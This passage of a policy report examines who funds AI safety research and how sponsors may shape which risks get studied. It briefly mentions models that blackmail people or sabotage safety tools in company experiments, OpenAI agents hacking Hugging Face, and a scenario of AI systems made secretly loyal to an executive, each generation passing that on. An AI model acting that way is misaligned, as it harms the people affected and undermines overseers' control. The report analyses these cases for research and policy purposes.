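| NSF Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20m planned | Up to $1.5m | Precise safety guarantees |
| UK Alignment Project | £27m | £50,000 to £1m | Misalignment |
| UK Challenge Fund | £5m | Up to £200,000 | Misuse and security |
| UK systemic safety grants | About £4m | Up to £200,000 | Structural risk |
| ARIA Safeguarded AI | £59m | Varies | Formal proof, now mainly for cybersecurity |
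| ARIA Scaling Trust | £49.8m | £100,000 to £3m | Secure dealings between agents |
| Schmidt Sciences 2026 call | No total given | Up to $5m or more | Misalignment, evaluation, oversight, groups of agents |

ARIA's two programmes total almost £109 million, four times as much as the Alignment Project. Public money has therefore partly offset the companies' preferences, since multi-agent safety and safety by design were among the agendas companies seemed least likely to pursue. None of these programmes focuses mainly on digital minds, concentration of power or s-risk.

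### Company credits and company models

Companies also support outside researchers directly. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered safety researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for Tinker, the company's service for fine-tuning (further training) models. The company had recently released two open-weight models, which anyone can download.

Its list of promising subjects includes reward hacking, safeguards that survive further training, training that helps people defend computer systems more than it helps attackers, and how training on a narrow task can make a model misbehave more generally. Researchers can study nearly all of these by fine-tuning models, which the credits pay for. The results would also help Thinking Machines Lab release its own models more safely.

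The company said its list was deliberately incomplete and invited other ideas. But researchers can't use credits to pay a student's stipend or compensate study participants. Credits reduce the cost of computational papers, which were already cheap, but not the cost of a $300,000 study of people. A grant like this can therefore influence what researchers study even if the company never rejects an unwelcome subject.

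Limited access to models also restricts what researchers can study. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* argues that universities find it increasingly hard to question, reproduce or contest research on proprietary systems. The difficulty depends on the question. Anyone who can send prompts to a model can look for jailbreaks, but interpretability research usually requires the model's weights. Academics therefore mostly do this work on open models and have to argue that their findings apply to the strongest closed ones.

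Other questions need material that companies rarely share. Researchers need versions of a model saved during training, like those used in the experiments on OpenAI's o3, to find out whether training has taught it to please its grader. Records of people's conversations with chatbots would help them study how chatbots change people's beliefs over a year. Academics can recruit their own participants instead, but one of Bo and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that companies update models too often for human studies to keep up.

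Schmidt Sciences offers its grantees computing power and credits with leading AI companies. Grantees can use the computing power to train open models and study their internals without a company's help. The credits let them test the strongest models, but only through the access the companies choose to sell.

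## Does money cause the pattern or follow it?

Suppose Ana stops studying collusion, accepts a foundation's grant and publishes a paper on scheming. A grants database would then link the foundation to scheming research. That link could have at least four explanations.

The foundation may have steered Ana away from collusion, or it may have chosen her because she had already settled on scheming. The same essays may also have convinced both Ana and the foundation's staff that scheming was the greater danger, in which case she might have changed subject even without the foundation. Or new models may have made scheming observable. If a company releases a model that lies to its testers, Ana and other researchers can experiment on it.

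These explanations make different predictions.

| Explanation | What comes first | What researchers without the money do | What happens if the sponsor leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | The offer of money | Study other subjects | Researchers change subject |
| Selection | The researcher's own interest | Stay with the subject while they can afford to | Researchers find other money or leave the field |
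| Shared beliefs | An argument that persuades sponsor and researcher alike | Move towards the same subject | Little changes |
| Observable threats | A model that shows the behaviour | Take up the subject too | Little changes while researchers can still use the models |

The field's history has likely examples of each. MATS steered some of its fellows when it cut back on interpretability mentors. Manifund's regrantors selected Timaeus, whose founders already knew which mathematics they wanted to use. Holden Karnofsky's early grants and the research that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano led at OpenAI grew out of shared beliefs. Many machine learning researchers took up safety soon after ChatGPT gave them a new kind of system to test.

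Money can also affect what people believe and what they can observe. A foundation that pays for introductory courses influences which arguments newcomers hear. With funding for computing, researchers can train a model organism that schemes instead of waiting for a model to start scheming. Someone who looked only at the year before Ana's grant might attribute her change of subject to shared beliefs and miss the course that the same foundation had paid for five years earlier.

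### A subject that loses its funder

The clearest way to look for steering is to watch what happens to a subject when its funding stops. In a hypothetical case, a subject's output grows by 20%, from 20 papers a year to 24, in the two years after its main funder leaves, while comparable subjects that kept their funders grow by 60%.

expected papers = 20 × 1.6 = 32

shortfall = 32 − 24 = 8

The subject grew by a fifth without its funder, but it has a quarter fewer papers than it would have had if it had kept pace with the others. This shortfall is visible only when the subject is compared with the others. Economists call this method of comparing changes between groups difference-in-differences.

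The method assumes that the subject would have grown by 60% if the funder had stayed. That is doubtful if the funder left because it expected little progress, since others may have thought the same. The method also assumes that nothing else affected the subject and its comparison group differently during those two years.

The estimate also assumes that the funder's departure didn't affect the comparison subjects. Suppose the comparison group is a single subject that grew from 20 papers to 32, and that four of its new papers came from people who had left the subject that lost its funder. Without those four papers, the comparison subject would have grown to only 28, or by 40%. Expected output for the subject that lost its funder would then be 28 papers, and the shortfall would be four, half of the original estimate. The original estimate would have counted the same four papers twice, as a loss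 to one subject and as growth in the other.

Chance also matters when the numbers are this small. If papers appear independently of one another, a subject that averages 32 a year has a standard deviation (a measure of ordinary variation) of √32, or about 5.7. Chance alone would produce 24 or fewer papers in roughly one year in 11.

AI safety data rarely meet these conditions. The FTX Future Fund's collapse affected many subjects at once, which left no obvious comparison group, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month. Good Ventures' refusal to fund work on digital minds affected one subject, but it was brief, and the big conferences publish too few papers on AI welfare for a count to show a decline. No major funder has left larger subjects such as interpretability.

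Other fields have better data. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used the method to study American scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues. Such collaborations had come under suspicion as US-China relations worsened and the US Department of Justice ran its China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage. The study matched 6,926 of these scientists with 13,685 similar ones whose foreign collaborators were all from countries other than China.

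The two groups of scientists looked alike before 2019. Afterwards, those with Chinese ties received 17.5% less federal funding a year than the others and moved further from their usual topics. They were already moving before they won any new grants, so Li and colleagues think funding was only part of the reason. Some may have feared an investigation, or guessed which topics would soon be hard to fund. A grants database would not show these reactions. Oliver Habryka worried about a similar response when Good Ventures narrowed its giving.

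Even this study had trouble with its comparison group. Among scientists of Asian descent, those with Chinese collaborators changed topics about as much as those without. Li and colleagues suggest that the second group also felt under pressure. If so, the policy affected the comparison group too, and the method understates the policy's effect.

By the end of 2021, 8% of scientists with Chinese ties and 5% of the others had stopped publishing altogether. A survey of working scientists would not have included any of them.

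### The price of a new topic

In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) estimated how much money it takes to get health researchers to change topics. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) lets scientists propose their own projects, but it also invites applications for money set aside for particular subjects. Thomas Insel, who directed its mental health institute, said it used these invitations partly to open up neglected fields.

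Kyle Myers paired potential applicants with calls, which gave him about 20 million pairs. For each pair, a computer program measured how similar the scientist's earlier papers were to the call, giving most weight to rare terms that appeared in both. Myers then checked who had applied. Scientists applied in only about one pair in 1,800, and he used those cases to work out how they weighed money against familiarity:

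change of topic that extra money buys = effect of money on applying ÷ effect of similarity on applying

He also had to account for competition. A generous funding call attracts more applicants, so a scientist might ignore it because the odds of winning look poor rather than because the topic is unfamiliar.

Familiarity mattered far more than money. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being among the 1% of scientists whose work was most similar to a funding call had roughly 100 times as much effect as being at the 80th percentile. Myers estimated that it took a fourfold increase in expected grant money to move a scientist's next project by one standard deviation. The abstract of an earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put this at an extra $1 million a year.

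Expected money is the size of a grant multiplied by the chance of winning it. A one-in-five chance at a $100,000 grant is worth $20,000 in expected money. A funder could quadruple that by offering $400,000 at the same odds, or by raising the chance of winning the $100,000 grant to 80%.

A standard deviation is a modest change of topic. Myers gives the example of virologists who have just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. A very similar next project would be testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys, while an average one might be a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV. The virologists would need about four times as much expected money to be as willing to take the average project as the very similar one.

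If AI safety researchers were as reluctant to change subjects as virologists, most grants to established researchers would go to people who already wanted to study the subject being funded. A small grant might let someone continue with a subject, but it would seldom persuade them to switch. AI safety researchers can probably switch more easily, though. Biomedical laboratories often buy single instruments that cost more than $100,000, whereas a student who moves from interpretability to research on scheming can keep the same computer and many of the same skills. Moving from adversarial robustness to gradual disempowerment would be harder, because the student would have to learn social science.

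The estimate is also weak evidence about people at the start of their careers, because Myers compared calls with scientists' previous publications, and a graduate choosing a first subject has few or none. Li and colleagues found some evidence that junior scientists changed topics more readily than senior ones. Sponsors probably have the most influence on what people study through fellowships and doctoral funding, which reach people before they have years of expertise to give up.

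Part of the health researchers' reluctance may have come from the topics themselves. NIH staff told Myers they used calls to fill gaps in what the agency funded, and scientists may have had good reasons for avoiding some of those gaps. But the calls attracted more productive scientists, which may have more than made up for the extra cost, so a funder can pay a lot to steer researchers and still get good value.

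The effects may not last. Citing the earlier draft, Dinerstein (2019) reports in *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* that many researchers went back to their main interests when their grants ended. This is a second-hand account of an unfinished paper, but it fits with how hard it is for researchers to change subjects. A funder that wanted a permanent change would have to keep paying, or train people who had no earlier subject to go back to.

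Grants may also change more than the research they fund. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) compared large European Union and NIH programmes using both the descriptions of funded projects and the resulting papers. The programmes clearly changed the projects, but had a more moderate effect on the papers. Some applicants may have described old work in new terms. A database of grants such as Trace would probably overstate steering for the same reason.

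### When companies fund research on their own products

Unlike the NIH, some sponsors have products to protect, and the closest parallel to AI for evidence about them is research on social media. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. It found that 49% of the articles had at least one author who had recently worked for, collaborated with or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, though only 20% of the articles gave any indication of a tie.

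This is a broad definition of influence. A paper with ten authors would meet it if one of them had written a paper with a Google employee three years earlier. Only 21% of all authors had a tie to industry, and 10% of authors accounted for 79% of the years of industry funding and collaboration.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues then sorted the articles into five topics by the works they cited. If ties to the companies were unrelated to topic, about half of the articles on each topic should have had them. That was roughly true of mental health, political behaviour and social networks. But ties were more common in research on why users share misinformation, and scarce in research on platform dynamics, which is more likely to find fault with the platforms. The misinformation group had nearly twice as many articles as the platform group, but its articles each received about half as many citations. That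 would be odd if scientific interest alone explained the number of misinformation articles, although citation habits also differ between topics.

The pattern could come from steering or selection, and the study states that it can't distinguish between them. Companies may have drawn researchers towards studying user behaviour, or supported people who were already interested in it. Access to data is another possible explanation. For years, platforms gave outside researchers some information about what users posted but very little about how their algorithms chose what people saw. An academic with no industry money might therefore have studied users because data on them were available. In that case, companies would still have influenced what was studied, but through access to data instead of grants.

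An earlier paper by the same four researchers, *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025), describes how such influence might work. It reviews the methods companies have used to influence research on their products. Some are plainly objectionable, such as hiding internal studies. Exxon had accurate predictions of global warming by the late 1970s and kept them private. Other methods involve no dishonest science.

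One way companies can influence a field is to fund research that distracts from the harm their own products do. Coca-Cola has paid for studies of how inactivity contributes to obesity, and tobacco companies promoted research on asbestos and lung cancer. Inactivity and asbestos do cause harm, and the scientists may have done excellent work. But the more studies there are of inactivity, the less sugar seems to matter, so the literature as a whole can mislead even if every study in it is correct.

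Another method is what philosophers of science call industrial selection. For example, drug companies supported scientists whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeats were safe and effective. These scientists published more and became prominent, and their methods spread without the companies needing to change anyone's mind.

An invented example shows how quickly this can change a field. Five professors study misalignment and five study collusion. A sponsor pays for two students for each misalignment professor, and all the students stay in the field and keep studying misalignment. The field now has 15 people working on misalignment and five on collusion. Misalignment's share has risen from 50% to 75%, even though every professor would truthfully say that the sponsor had no effect on what they studied.

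AI companies' research only partly fits the idea of distraction. If they were trying to divert attention from their products, they would favour research on harms attributed to users and avoid research on harms attributed to products. As expected, they have published less than universities on medical uses and misinformation. But they have also published experiments in which their own models blackmail people or sabotage safety tools, which is hard to see as a distraction from the product.

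Sponsors can also influence people they never pay, by funding work that others read. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) used acknowledgements to sort 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences by funder.

| Funding | Papers | Median citations |
|---|---|---|
| Large technology companies and other industry | 4,801 | 86 |
| Public and non-profit funders | 25,190 | 44 |
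| No funder named | 19,820 | 10 |

Industry funded about one paper in ten, but the typical paper it funded received almost twice as many citations as one with public or charitable money. A sponsor can therefore be prominent in a field without funding most of it. The same could be true of Coefficient Giving, which about 5% of safety papers acknowledge, but nobody has yet done a similar citation count for papers funded by AI safety donors.

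Citation counts don't explain why the industry papers did so well. Companies may pick researchers who were already successful, and they also release tools that thousands of people use and cite, such as Meta's programming library PyTorch. Either would produce the same gap without changing what anyone studies. Gnewuch and Ruas also describe industry-funded research as increasingly insular because it cites other industry-funded work more than average, but by the same measure, papers with public, charitable or no funding cited their own category even more disproportionately.

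### Which lessons apply to philanthropists?

Selection works the same way whether the sponsor is a drug company or a foundation. Foundations should also find it hard to move established researchers to new topics, since a virologist's expertise is no easier to replace when the grant comes from a charity.

Foundations can also gain influence through the people they support. In the social media study, about a third of the articles' academic editors had industry ties, and editors who handled more articles were more likely to have such ties. AI safety has few journals, but senior researchers choose fellows, advise grantmakers and recommend people for jobs. Someone whose career began with a foundation's grant may later favor the kind of work the foundation favors, without consulting it.

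Foundations have a weaker motive for distraction than companies do. A foundation doesn't sell a chatbot, so it loses no revenue when a researcher shows that chatbots give bad medical advice. Some donors have money in AI companies (Macroscopic, for example, invested in Anthropic), and the new donors expected after those companies go public would presumably have more. But a foundation set up to prevent catastrophes might have the opposite bias to a company's. It could find alarming results more interesting than reassuring ones, or be slow to fund someone who wanted to show that scheming was unlikely.

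The comparison with social media research is weakest on control of data. A platform can stop a study by withdrawing access, as X did when it ended affordable access for academics. Foundations hold no comparable records of how AI systems behave, so a researcher whom every foundation turns down can still study an open model if someone else covers their living costs.

Foundation money is often much easier to trace than industry money, because many foundations publish lists of their grants. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked the CVs of academic editors, they found that public sources revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded them. Counts of acknowledgements in AI safety may also miss company credits, model access and informal gifts, which would make philanthropists look more important, relative to companies, than they are.

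### Who paid for the evidence?

Many of the people who measure AI safety funding depend on it. Coefficient Giving has supported CSET, which runs the Emerging Technology Observatory, and MATS, which supplied the figures on its own mentors and alumni. Manifund compiled the two main records of who gives what, and it appears as a funder in one of them. When Manifund estimated the return on early donations to Timaeus, it was assessing its own grantmaking. Anthropic itself reported how many of its fellows it later hired.

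There is no sign that a sponsor altered any of these figures, and both MATS and Coefficient Giving have published criticisms of their own decisions. Selection is again the more likely problem. People who count AI safety papers mostly think AI safety is important, and they use categories that the field's funders and companies helped define. They are more likely to ask whether a subject has enough money than whether the money has distorted it.

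Researchers outside AI safety also have funding ties. Bak-Coleman and colleagues disclosed that Microsoft had given money and computing credits to a University of Washington centre where two of them work, and that one of them had been named on a $50,000 Meta grant. A German state ministry and the VW Foundation partly funded Gnewuch and Ruas. None of these sponsors has an obvious stake in how researchers divide AI safety work among threat models, so these studies are a useful check, even though they examine other subjects.

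A direct test of whether funding changes what AI safety researchers study would compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one, and see what both groups were studying three years later. This would require rejected applicants' names, proposals and review scores. Funders and fellowship programmes hold those records, so an independent study of their influence would need their cooperation.

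## Which risks might funders and employers have reason to avoid?

Some research could harm the interests of whoever pays for it. A study of how AI might concentrate power could identify the sponsor's own chief executive as a danger, and a study of how governments might slow AI development could lower the sponsor's share price if governments acted on it. These two subjects are good places to check whether conflicts of interest have much effect on which AI risks get studied.

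### How AI could help a few people seize power

Even dictators need soldiers to follow orders, officials to run ministries and workers to keep the economy going, so a coup can fail if enough of these people refuse. Forethought, a non-profit that studies how society could cope with superintelligent AI, argues in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI able to do all these jobs would remove that check.

Its argument depends partly on scale. Forethought estimates that if AI systems needed no more computation than a human brain, an AI company could afford to run 1 to 10 billion copies by 2030. Each could work 24 hours a day all year, about five times as long as a person, so together they could do the work of 5 to 50 billion people.

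Leaders could make an AI workforce openly loyal to themselves. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country that fears a rival rushes to buy robot soldiers. Engineers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority, so the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders.

Loyalty could also be secret. A chief executive who has replaced most of a company's engineers with obedient AI systems could tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal, and that generation could do the same to the one after it. Eventually some of these systems might control military equipment, and no other human would need to know about their loyalty. Forethought thinks leaders of AI projects pose the greatest risk, ahead of officials and foreign spies.

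A few executives or officials might instead keep the best systems to themselves. They could use them to design weapons, hack military robots or find weaknesses in a constitution. They might not need to control a whole army, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough to seize power when other forces didn't intervene.

A coup carried out with AI doesn't require a misaligned system. Forethought thinks people would be less likely to attempt one with obviously misaligned systems, because they couldn't trust those systems. Progress on alignment could therefore make a coup easier, which makes the subject awkward for many safety researchers and their sponsors.

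Forethought's proposed remedies would also limit the sponsors' power. Forethought wants AI companies to audit their models for secret loyalties, adopt security that even senior executives can't override, and share their most capable systems with several independent parties. It wants governments to buy military AI from more than one supplier and to prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup.

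AI may never lead to an extreme concentration of power. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, points out in its introduction to the topic, *Extreme power concentration*, that AI might not improve itself fast enough to give anyone a lasting lead. Voters, courts and most powerful people also have good reasons to resist. Some concentration might reduce other dangers, since a single developer would face less pressure to cut corners and fewer people could use AI to make biological weapons. A funder who worries mainly about misalignment could therefore sincerely prefer one cautious developer to many reckless ones.

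### Who pays for research on concentrated power?

The Future of Life Institute invited proposals on the subject in 2024, before Forethought's report came out. It offered up to $4 million and chose 13 projects, according to its *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*. One was for the news organisations CalMatters and The Markup to track AI companies' lobbying and campaign contributions, and another was for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* to investigate how AI developers gain influence over politics and the military. In 2025 the institute also supported an investigation of relations between large technology companies and governments.

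Forethought raised $5.2 million in a year from private donors and institutions, according to its Manifund page. Its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) sets out a 2026 budget of $4.1 million to $5.1 million, enough for 13 to 16 staff. Coups are only one of the subjects Forethought studies. Even if all of its money went to work on coups, that and the institute's programme would total $9.2 million, or about 6% of Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution.

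The Survival and Flourishing Fund is another possible source of money for research on concentrated power. In 2024 it created separate tracks for freedom and fairness because it thought reviewers who needed a bipartisan consensus might neglect both values. Its *S-Process Tracks* (2026) defines a free society partly as one where people needn't fear arbitrary interference from those in power. The Freedom track had its own three evaluators in 2026. Some of its grants may have paid for such research, but the track also covers other subjects, such as national sovereignty.

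80,000 Hours knew of only a few dozen people working on the threat, at a handful of organisations, and fewer still who did so full-time. If "a few dozen" means 40, that is less than 4% of the roughly 1,100 people in the 2025 headcount of AI safety. In September 2025, the only public grant round 80,000 Hours knew of was a $4 million programme, although it said more money was available privately.

### Why so little?

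A conflict of interest could explain these small numbers. AI companies don't want to advertise that their leaders might stage a coup, and governments have little reason to pay for research on how their own leaders might stage one. But some funders and AI company employees have supported this research. Joe Carlsmith, who moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic, praised the coup report in Forethought's fundraising appeal, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also supports Forethought. Coefficient Giving has recommended Forethought to other donors.

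In a comment on *New 80k problem profile*, a post about the 80,000 Hours article, a Coefficient Giving grantmaker rated concentrated power as at least as great a risk as an AI takeover. The grantmaker doubted that the field should have focused so much on misalignment, hoped that ten times as many people would be working on concentrated power by 2027, and invited them to apply for funding. This looks more like a funder changing its mind than protecting itself.

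Companies have also adopted rules against helping people seize power. *PowerBench* (2026), which tests how readily models help users shift power, notes that Anthropic's policy forbids assisting illegitimate concentrations of power and OpenAI's forbids eroding civic participation. Forethought says its research has informed AI companies' plans. It has also advised companies on model specs, which describe how their models should behave.

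These rules are easy for a company to accept until someone important wants an exception. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. But *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) points out that the constitution doesn't cover some specialised models, and that Anthropic confirmed it wouldn't necessarily use the document to train models for the American military. The rule may therefore be missing where Forethought thinks it matters most. The same article credits Anthropic with resisting a government more forcefully than any other major AI company has. Security measures that bind a company's own executives would be better evidence than these rules that the company takes the threat seriously, and Forethought planned to work with companies on such safeguards.

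Researchers can also make work on secret loyalties easier to fund by focusing on a less awkward culprit. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) describe secret loyalties as a threat to American national security. They list foreign states first among the likely attackers, followed by insiders, misaligned AI agents and terrorists, and ask the US government to fund research on detection. This research might help against any of these culprits, since audits of models and training data could catch a chief executive as well as a spy. But a programme that started with foreign spies would have less reason to study limits on an executive's authority. Banerjee and Aarne may emphasise foreign states simply because they consider them the greater danger.

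The shortage of research also has simpler explanations. The subject is new, and the people who study it disagree about whether to worry most about deliberate coups, economic forces or the loss of reliable information. 80,000 Hours also fears that the work could backfire by giving ambitious people ideas or starting a scramble for power. It advises most people to keep the risk in mind rather than work on it directly, and newcomers who take this advice will study something else even if no funder or employer objects.

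Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, gave a different reason for not spending more on American democracy. He told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that it was less neglected than other causes. That is reasonable for democracy in general, but AI-enabled coups are neglected by almost any measure. Newness and caution probably explain most of the funding shortage so far. If work on AI-enabled coups still lacks money after enough qualified people have applied, a conflict of interest will become a more plausible explanation.

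### Slowing or stopping AI development

Researchers who work on slowing AI study, for example, how inspectors could detect a large training run, how countries could check that others were obeying a treaty, and what evidence should trigger a pause. None of the counts of AI safety research has a separate category for this work. The conflict of interest is more direct than for research on coups, because a successful pause would stop companies from selling better models and would probably reduce the value of their shares.

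Some donors support work that could cost them money. Jaan Tallinn invested early in Anthropic, yet he gives money to promote off-switches and speed limits on AI development. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares among the people who evaluated grants for him. Both lead MIRI, which wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, and such a halt could cost Tallinn money.

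Good Ventures has been more cautious. Its cuts in 2024 affected groups associated with the rationalist community, including MIRI. Moskovitz and Habryka gave reasons such as reputation and limited attention, which had nothing to do with shares in AI companies. American law bars private foundations from funding election campaigns and severely limits their support for lobbying. These rules help explain why advocates of an AI pause struggle to raise money, but foundations can still fund research on how to verify a pause.

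Such research also needs people who understand chips, inspections and diplomacy, and there are few of them. Coefficient Giving has funded think-tank research on securing AI chips, which could help governments enforce a pause. The same research could also help one country stay ahead of another, so funding it doesn't show that a funder wants to slow AI development.

Safety research may speed up AI development. Training on human feedback made chatbots less harmful but also much better products. Better safeguards can reassure customers and regulators, which lets a company release a model sooner. Tools that automate safety research might automate other AI research too. But companies would have fixed many commercial faults without safety researchers, and evidence of a dangerous flaw can delay a release.

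A project helps if it advances safety more than it advances AI. Suppose powerful AI is eight years away and the safety work it requires would take ten, leaving a gap of 24 months. An extra project that completes six months of that work but brings powerful AI one month closer would shrink the gap to 19 months.

new gap = (120 − 6) − (96 − 1) = 19 months

The project has helped. But if it had made powerful AI arrive eight months sooner, the gap would have grown to 26 months, and the researchers would have made things worse despite achieving all their goals.

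Nobody knows how to measure either effect for a real project, so doctoral students have enough reason to avoid the question. Sponsors also benefit from the uncertainty, because a company gains nothing by discovering that its safety team brought the danger closer, and a foundation that paid for similar work might not want to know either.

Sponsors will at least tolerate people who raise the problem. Resolution used Coefficient Giving's money to hire Jeremy Gillen, although he has said publicly that its plans might speed up AI. But his job was to study agent foundations, so the grant did not pay for research on whether he was right.

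### New money from AI companies

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. The Associated Press (2026), in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, reported that it sold 980 million shares at $83 each and was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of the day. Its seven founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. Earlier in the year, Forbes estimated that each held slightly more than 1.8% of the company. If they still held that much after the listing, their pledges would be worth:

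7 × 1.8% × 80% × $1,750 billion ≈ $176 billion

The true figure is probably lower, because issuing new shares reduces the percentage that existing owners hold. The pledges cover all causes and aren't legally binding. Other employees have also pledged shares, and Anthropic has promised to match their donations.

The OpenAI Foundation's wealth comes from a different source, a stake of about 26% in OpenAI. At the company's valuation of roughly $850 billion in early 2026, that stake was worth about $220 billion. Stan reports that the foundation planned to spend $1 billion in 2026, and Manifund expects a quarter of that to go to AI safety.

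Berger's projection of about $40 billion a year in new philanthropy depended on both companies listing their shares. Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, had estimated that the listings would create $370 billion in charitable assets. Berger assumed that donors would spend 10% of that each year, or $37 billion. He compared this to four or five Gates Foundations, though it is less than a tenth of all American philanthropy.

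The spending rate could easily be lower. Many donors use donor-advised funds, accounts that give them a tax deduction immediately but let them choose charities later. No law requires these accounts to pay out by a particular date, and over a third of them make no grants in a typical year. At a rate of 5%, Berger's total would fall to $18.5 billion.

If donors gave AI safety even 5% of $40 billion, the field would receive $2 billion a year, more than Manifund's 13 funders together expected to give in 2026. But the amount would rise and fall with the companies' share prices. Anthropic's shares dropped below their $83 offer price within a week of the listing and were about 45% above it by 4 December. A gift of one million shares would have been worth $83 million at the offer price and about $120 million on that date.

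### Personal and financial ties

Funders and AI companies have long had close personal ties. When Open Philanthropy announced its grant to OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed that Holden Karnofsky shared a house with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, two OpenAI researchers who also advised the foundation. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, who later co-founded Anthropic. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025, and the March 2026 version of Wikipedia's article on Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, still listed him on the foundation's board.

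People move in other directions too. The OpenAI Foundation hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient Giving to lead its work on disease. Berger mentioned the hire to Smith while denying that Coefficient Giving was the "Anthropic Foundation", and said it tries to share notes with the other players. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Bálint Gyevnár, critics of the field who argued that AI safety is much wider than existential risk, evaluated applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's Fairness track in 2025.

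The ties in these disclosures make it harder for an outsider to judge whether a foundation backed a company's view of safety because of the arguments or because its staff trusted their friends. The disclosures don't show that anyone made a dishonest decision. The field was small, so people who had thought about AI risk for years were likely to know one another.

Coefficient Giving has tried to remove one financial conflict of interest. It sometimes supports for-profit AI and biosecurity companies through investments that could leave it owning shares. The Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving will now give any such shares to the foundation as soon as it receives them. Coefficient Giving wants its policy work to remain credibly independent, so by default neither it nor Good Ventures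 will keep an interest in the companies it funds.

This policy is a strong safeguard against a foundation being lenient with a company it partly owns, but it doesn't cover shares that staff, board members or outside donors may own. If Anthropic employees become major donors, Coefficient Giving could depend on people who own AI shares even if it owns none itself.

### Who investigates the companies?

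In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in two outside organisations to analyse the incident, including Redwood Research, whose chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped investigate.

Redwood could do this partly because of philanthropy. Coefficient Giving helped it get started and gave it $36 million in November 2025. Berger said that safety organisations like Redwood clearly wouldn't exist without such support, and that you wouldn't necessarily want companies "regulating themselves". In September 2026 Coefficient Giving reported that two of its grantmakers had recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over the next two years.

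Grants have an advantage over fees because a foundation can keep paying Redwood whatever Redwood finds. If OpenAI were Redwood's main customer, Redwood might worry about losing future work if it published an embarrassing report. But OpenAI still decided whom to invite, so even with grant funding, Redwood depends on companies for access.

Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on how much those companies are worth. This does not yet describe Redwood well, since most of the money Coefficient Giving has given away came from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune. It could if people with AI shares replace Good Ventures as the main donors.

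Redwood would have a new kind of conflict if much of its money came from Anthropic's shareholders, who have a financial interest in Anthropic's success against rivals such as OpenAI. People might reasonably suspect Redwood of investigating OpenAI too harshly or Anthropic too gently, even if it treated both companies alike.

A serious accident might also make AI shares fall sharply, and donors who hold them could have much less to give just when the public most wanted an independent investigation. An organisation with two years' money in the bank could carry on, but one that relied on monthly gifts of shares might have to dismiss the people who understood the accident best.

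### Will donors favour their employers' view of safety?

Critics fear that donors from Anthropic will let the company's ideas guide their giving. The company's work is based on the belief that people can learn to align very powerful AI and will learn faster by working with the best models. Donors who agree might fund technical research that AI companies can use, but neglect campaigns to restrict those companies. A researcher who considered Anthropic reckless would then struggle to find a grant, even though nobody had blacklisted them.

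Donors from Anthropic could influence which risks get studied even if they all sold their shares. People who joined the company had usually already decided that building advanced AI could be worthwhile, and those who disagreed were more likely to stay away or leave. Selling shares wouldn't change this belief, and if people who held it came to provide most of the field's money, it would affect what everyone else studied.

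There are good replies to this concern. Berger points out that the potential donors at Anthropic are individuals, not a single foundation, and says he has no idea how they will spend their money. These donors know the technology well, and some may have seen problems at the company that outsiders haven't. Carlsmith's support for research on coups shows that at least one employee values work that could embarrass his employer. A few hundred donors who disagreed with one another would also make the field less dependent on Good Ventures.

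But hundreds of donors won't decide independently if they all rely on the same few advisers. Coefficient Giving is an obvious adviser for donors with little time, and Smith describes it as a favourite of Anthropic's executives. It is already planning for new donors by helping organisations grow large enough to use their money. Groups it hasn't chosen may be too small to attract those donors' attention.

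### Keeping donors at a distance

Regranting, which Manifund already uses, is the easiest remedy to start, but the donor still chooses the regrantors and could avoid criticism by picking only sympathetic ones. The Survival and Flourishing Fund goes further by creating separate panels for values it expects its main panel to overlook. A donor could create similar panels for concentrated power or for slowing AI, and appoint evaluators who already think those subjects are important.

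Recusal means that a grantmaker takes no part in a decision where they have a personal interest. A grantmaker married to an Anthropic employee, for example, could step aside when their foundation considers funding a group that investigates Anthropic. This works for decisions about a particular organisation, but it can't correct a belief that nearly everyone in the office shares, such as the belief that misalignment matters more than coups.

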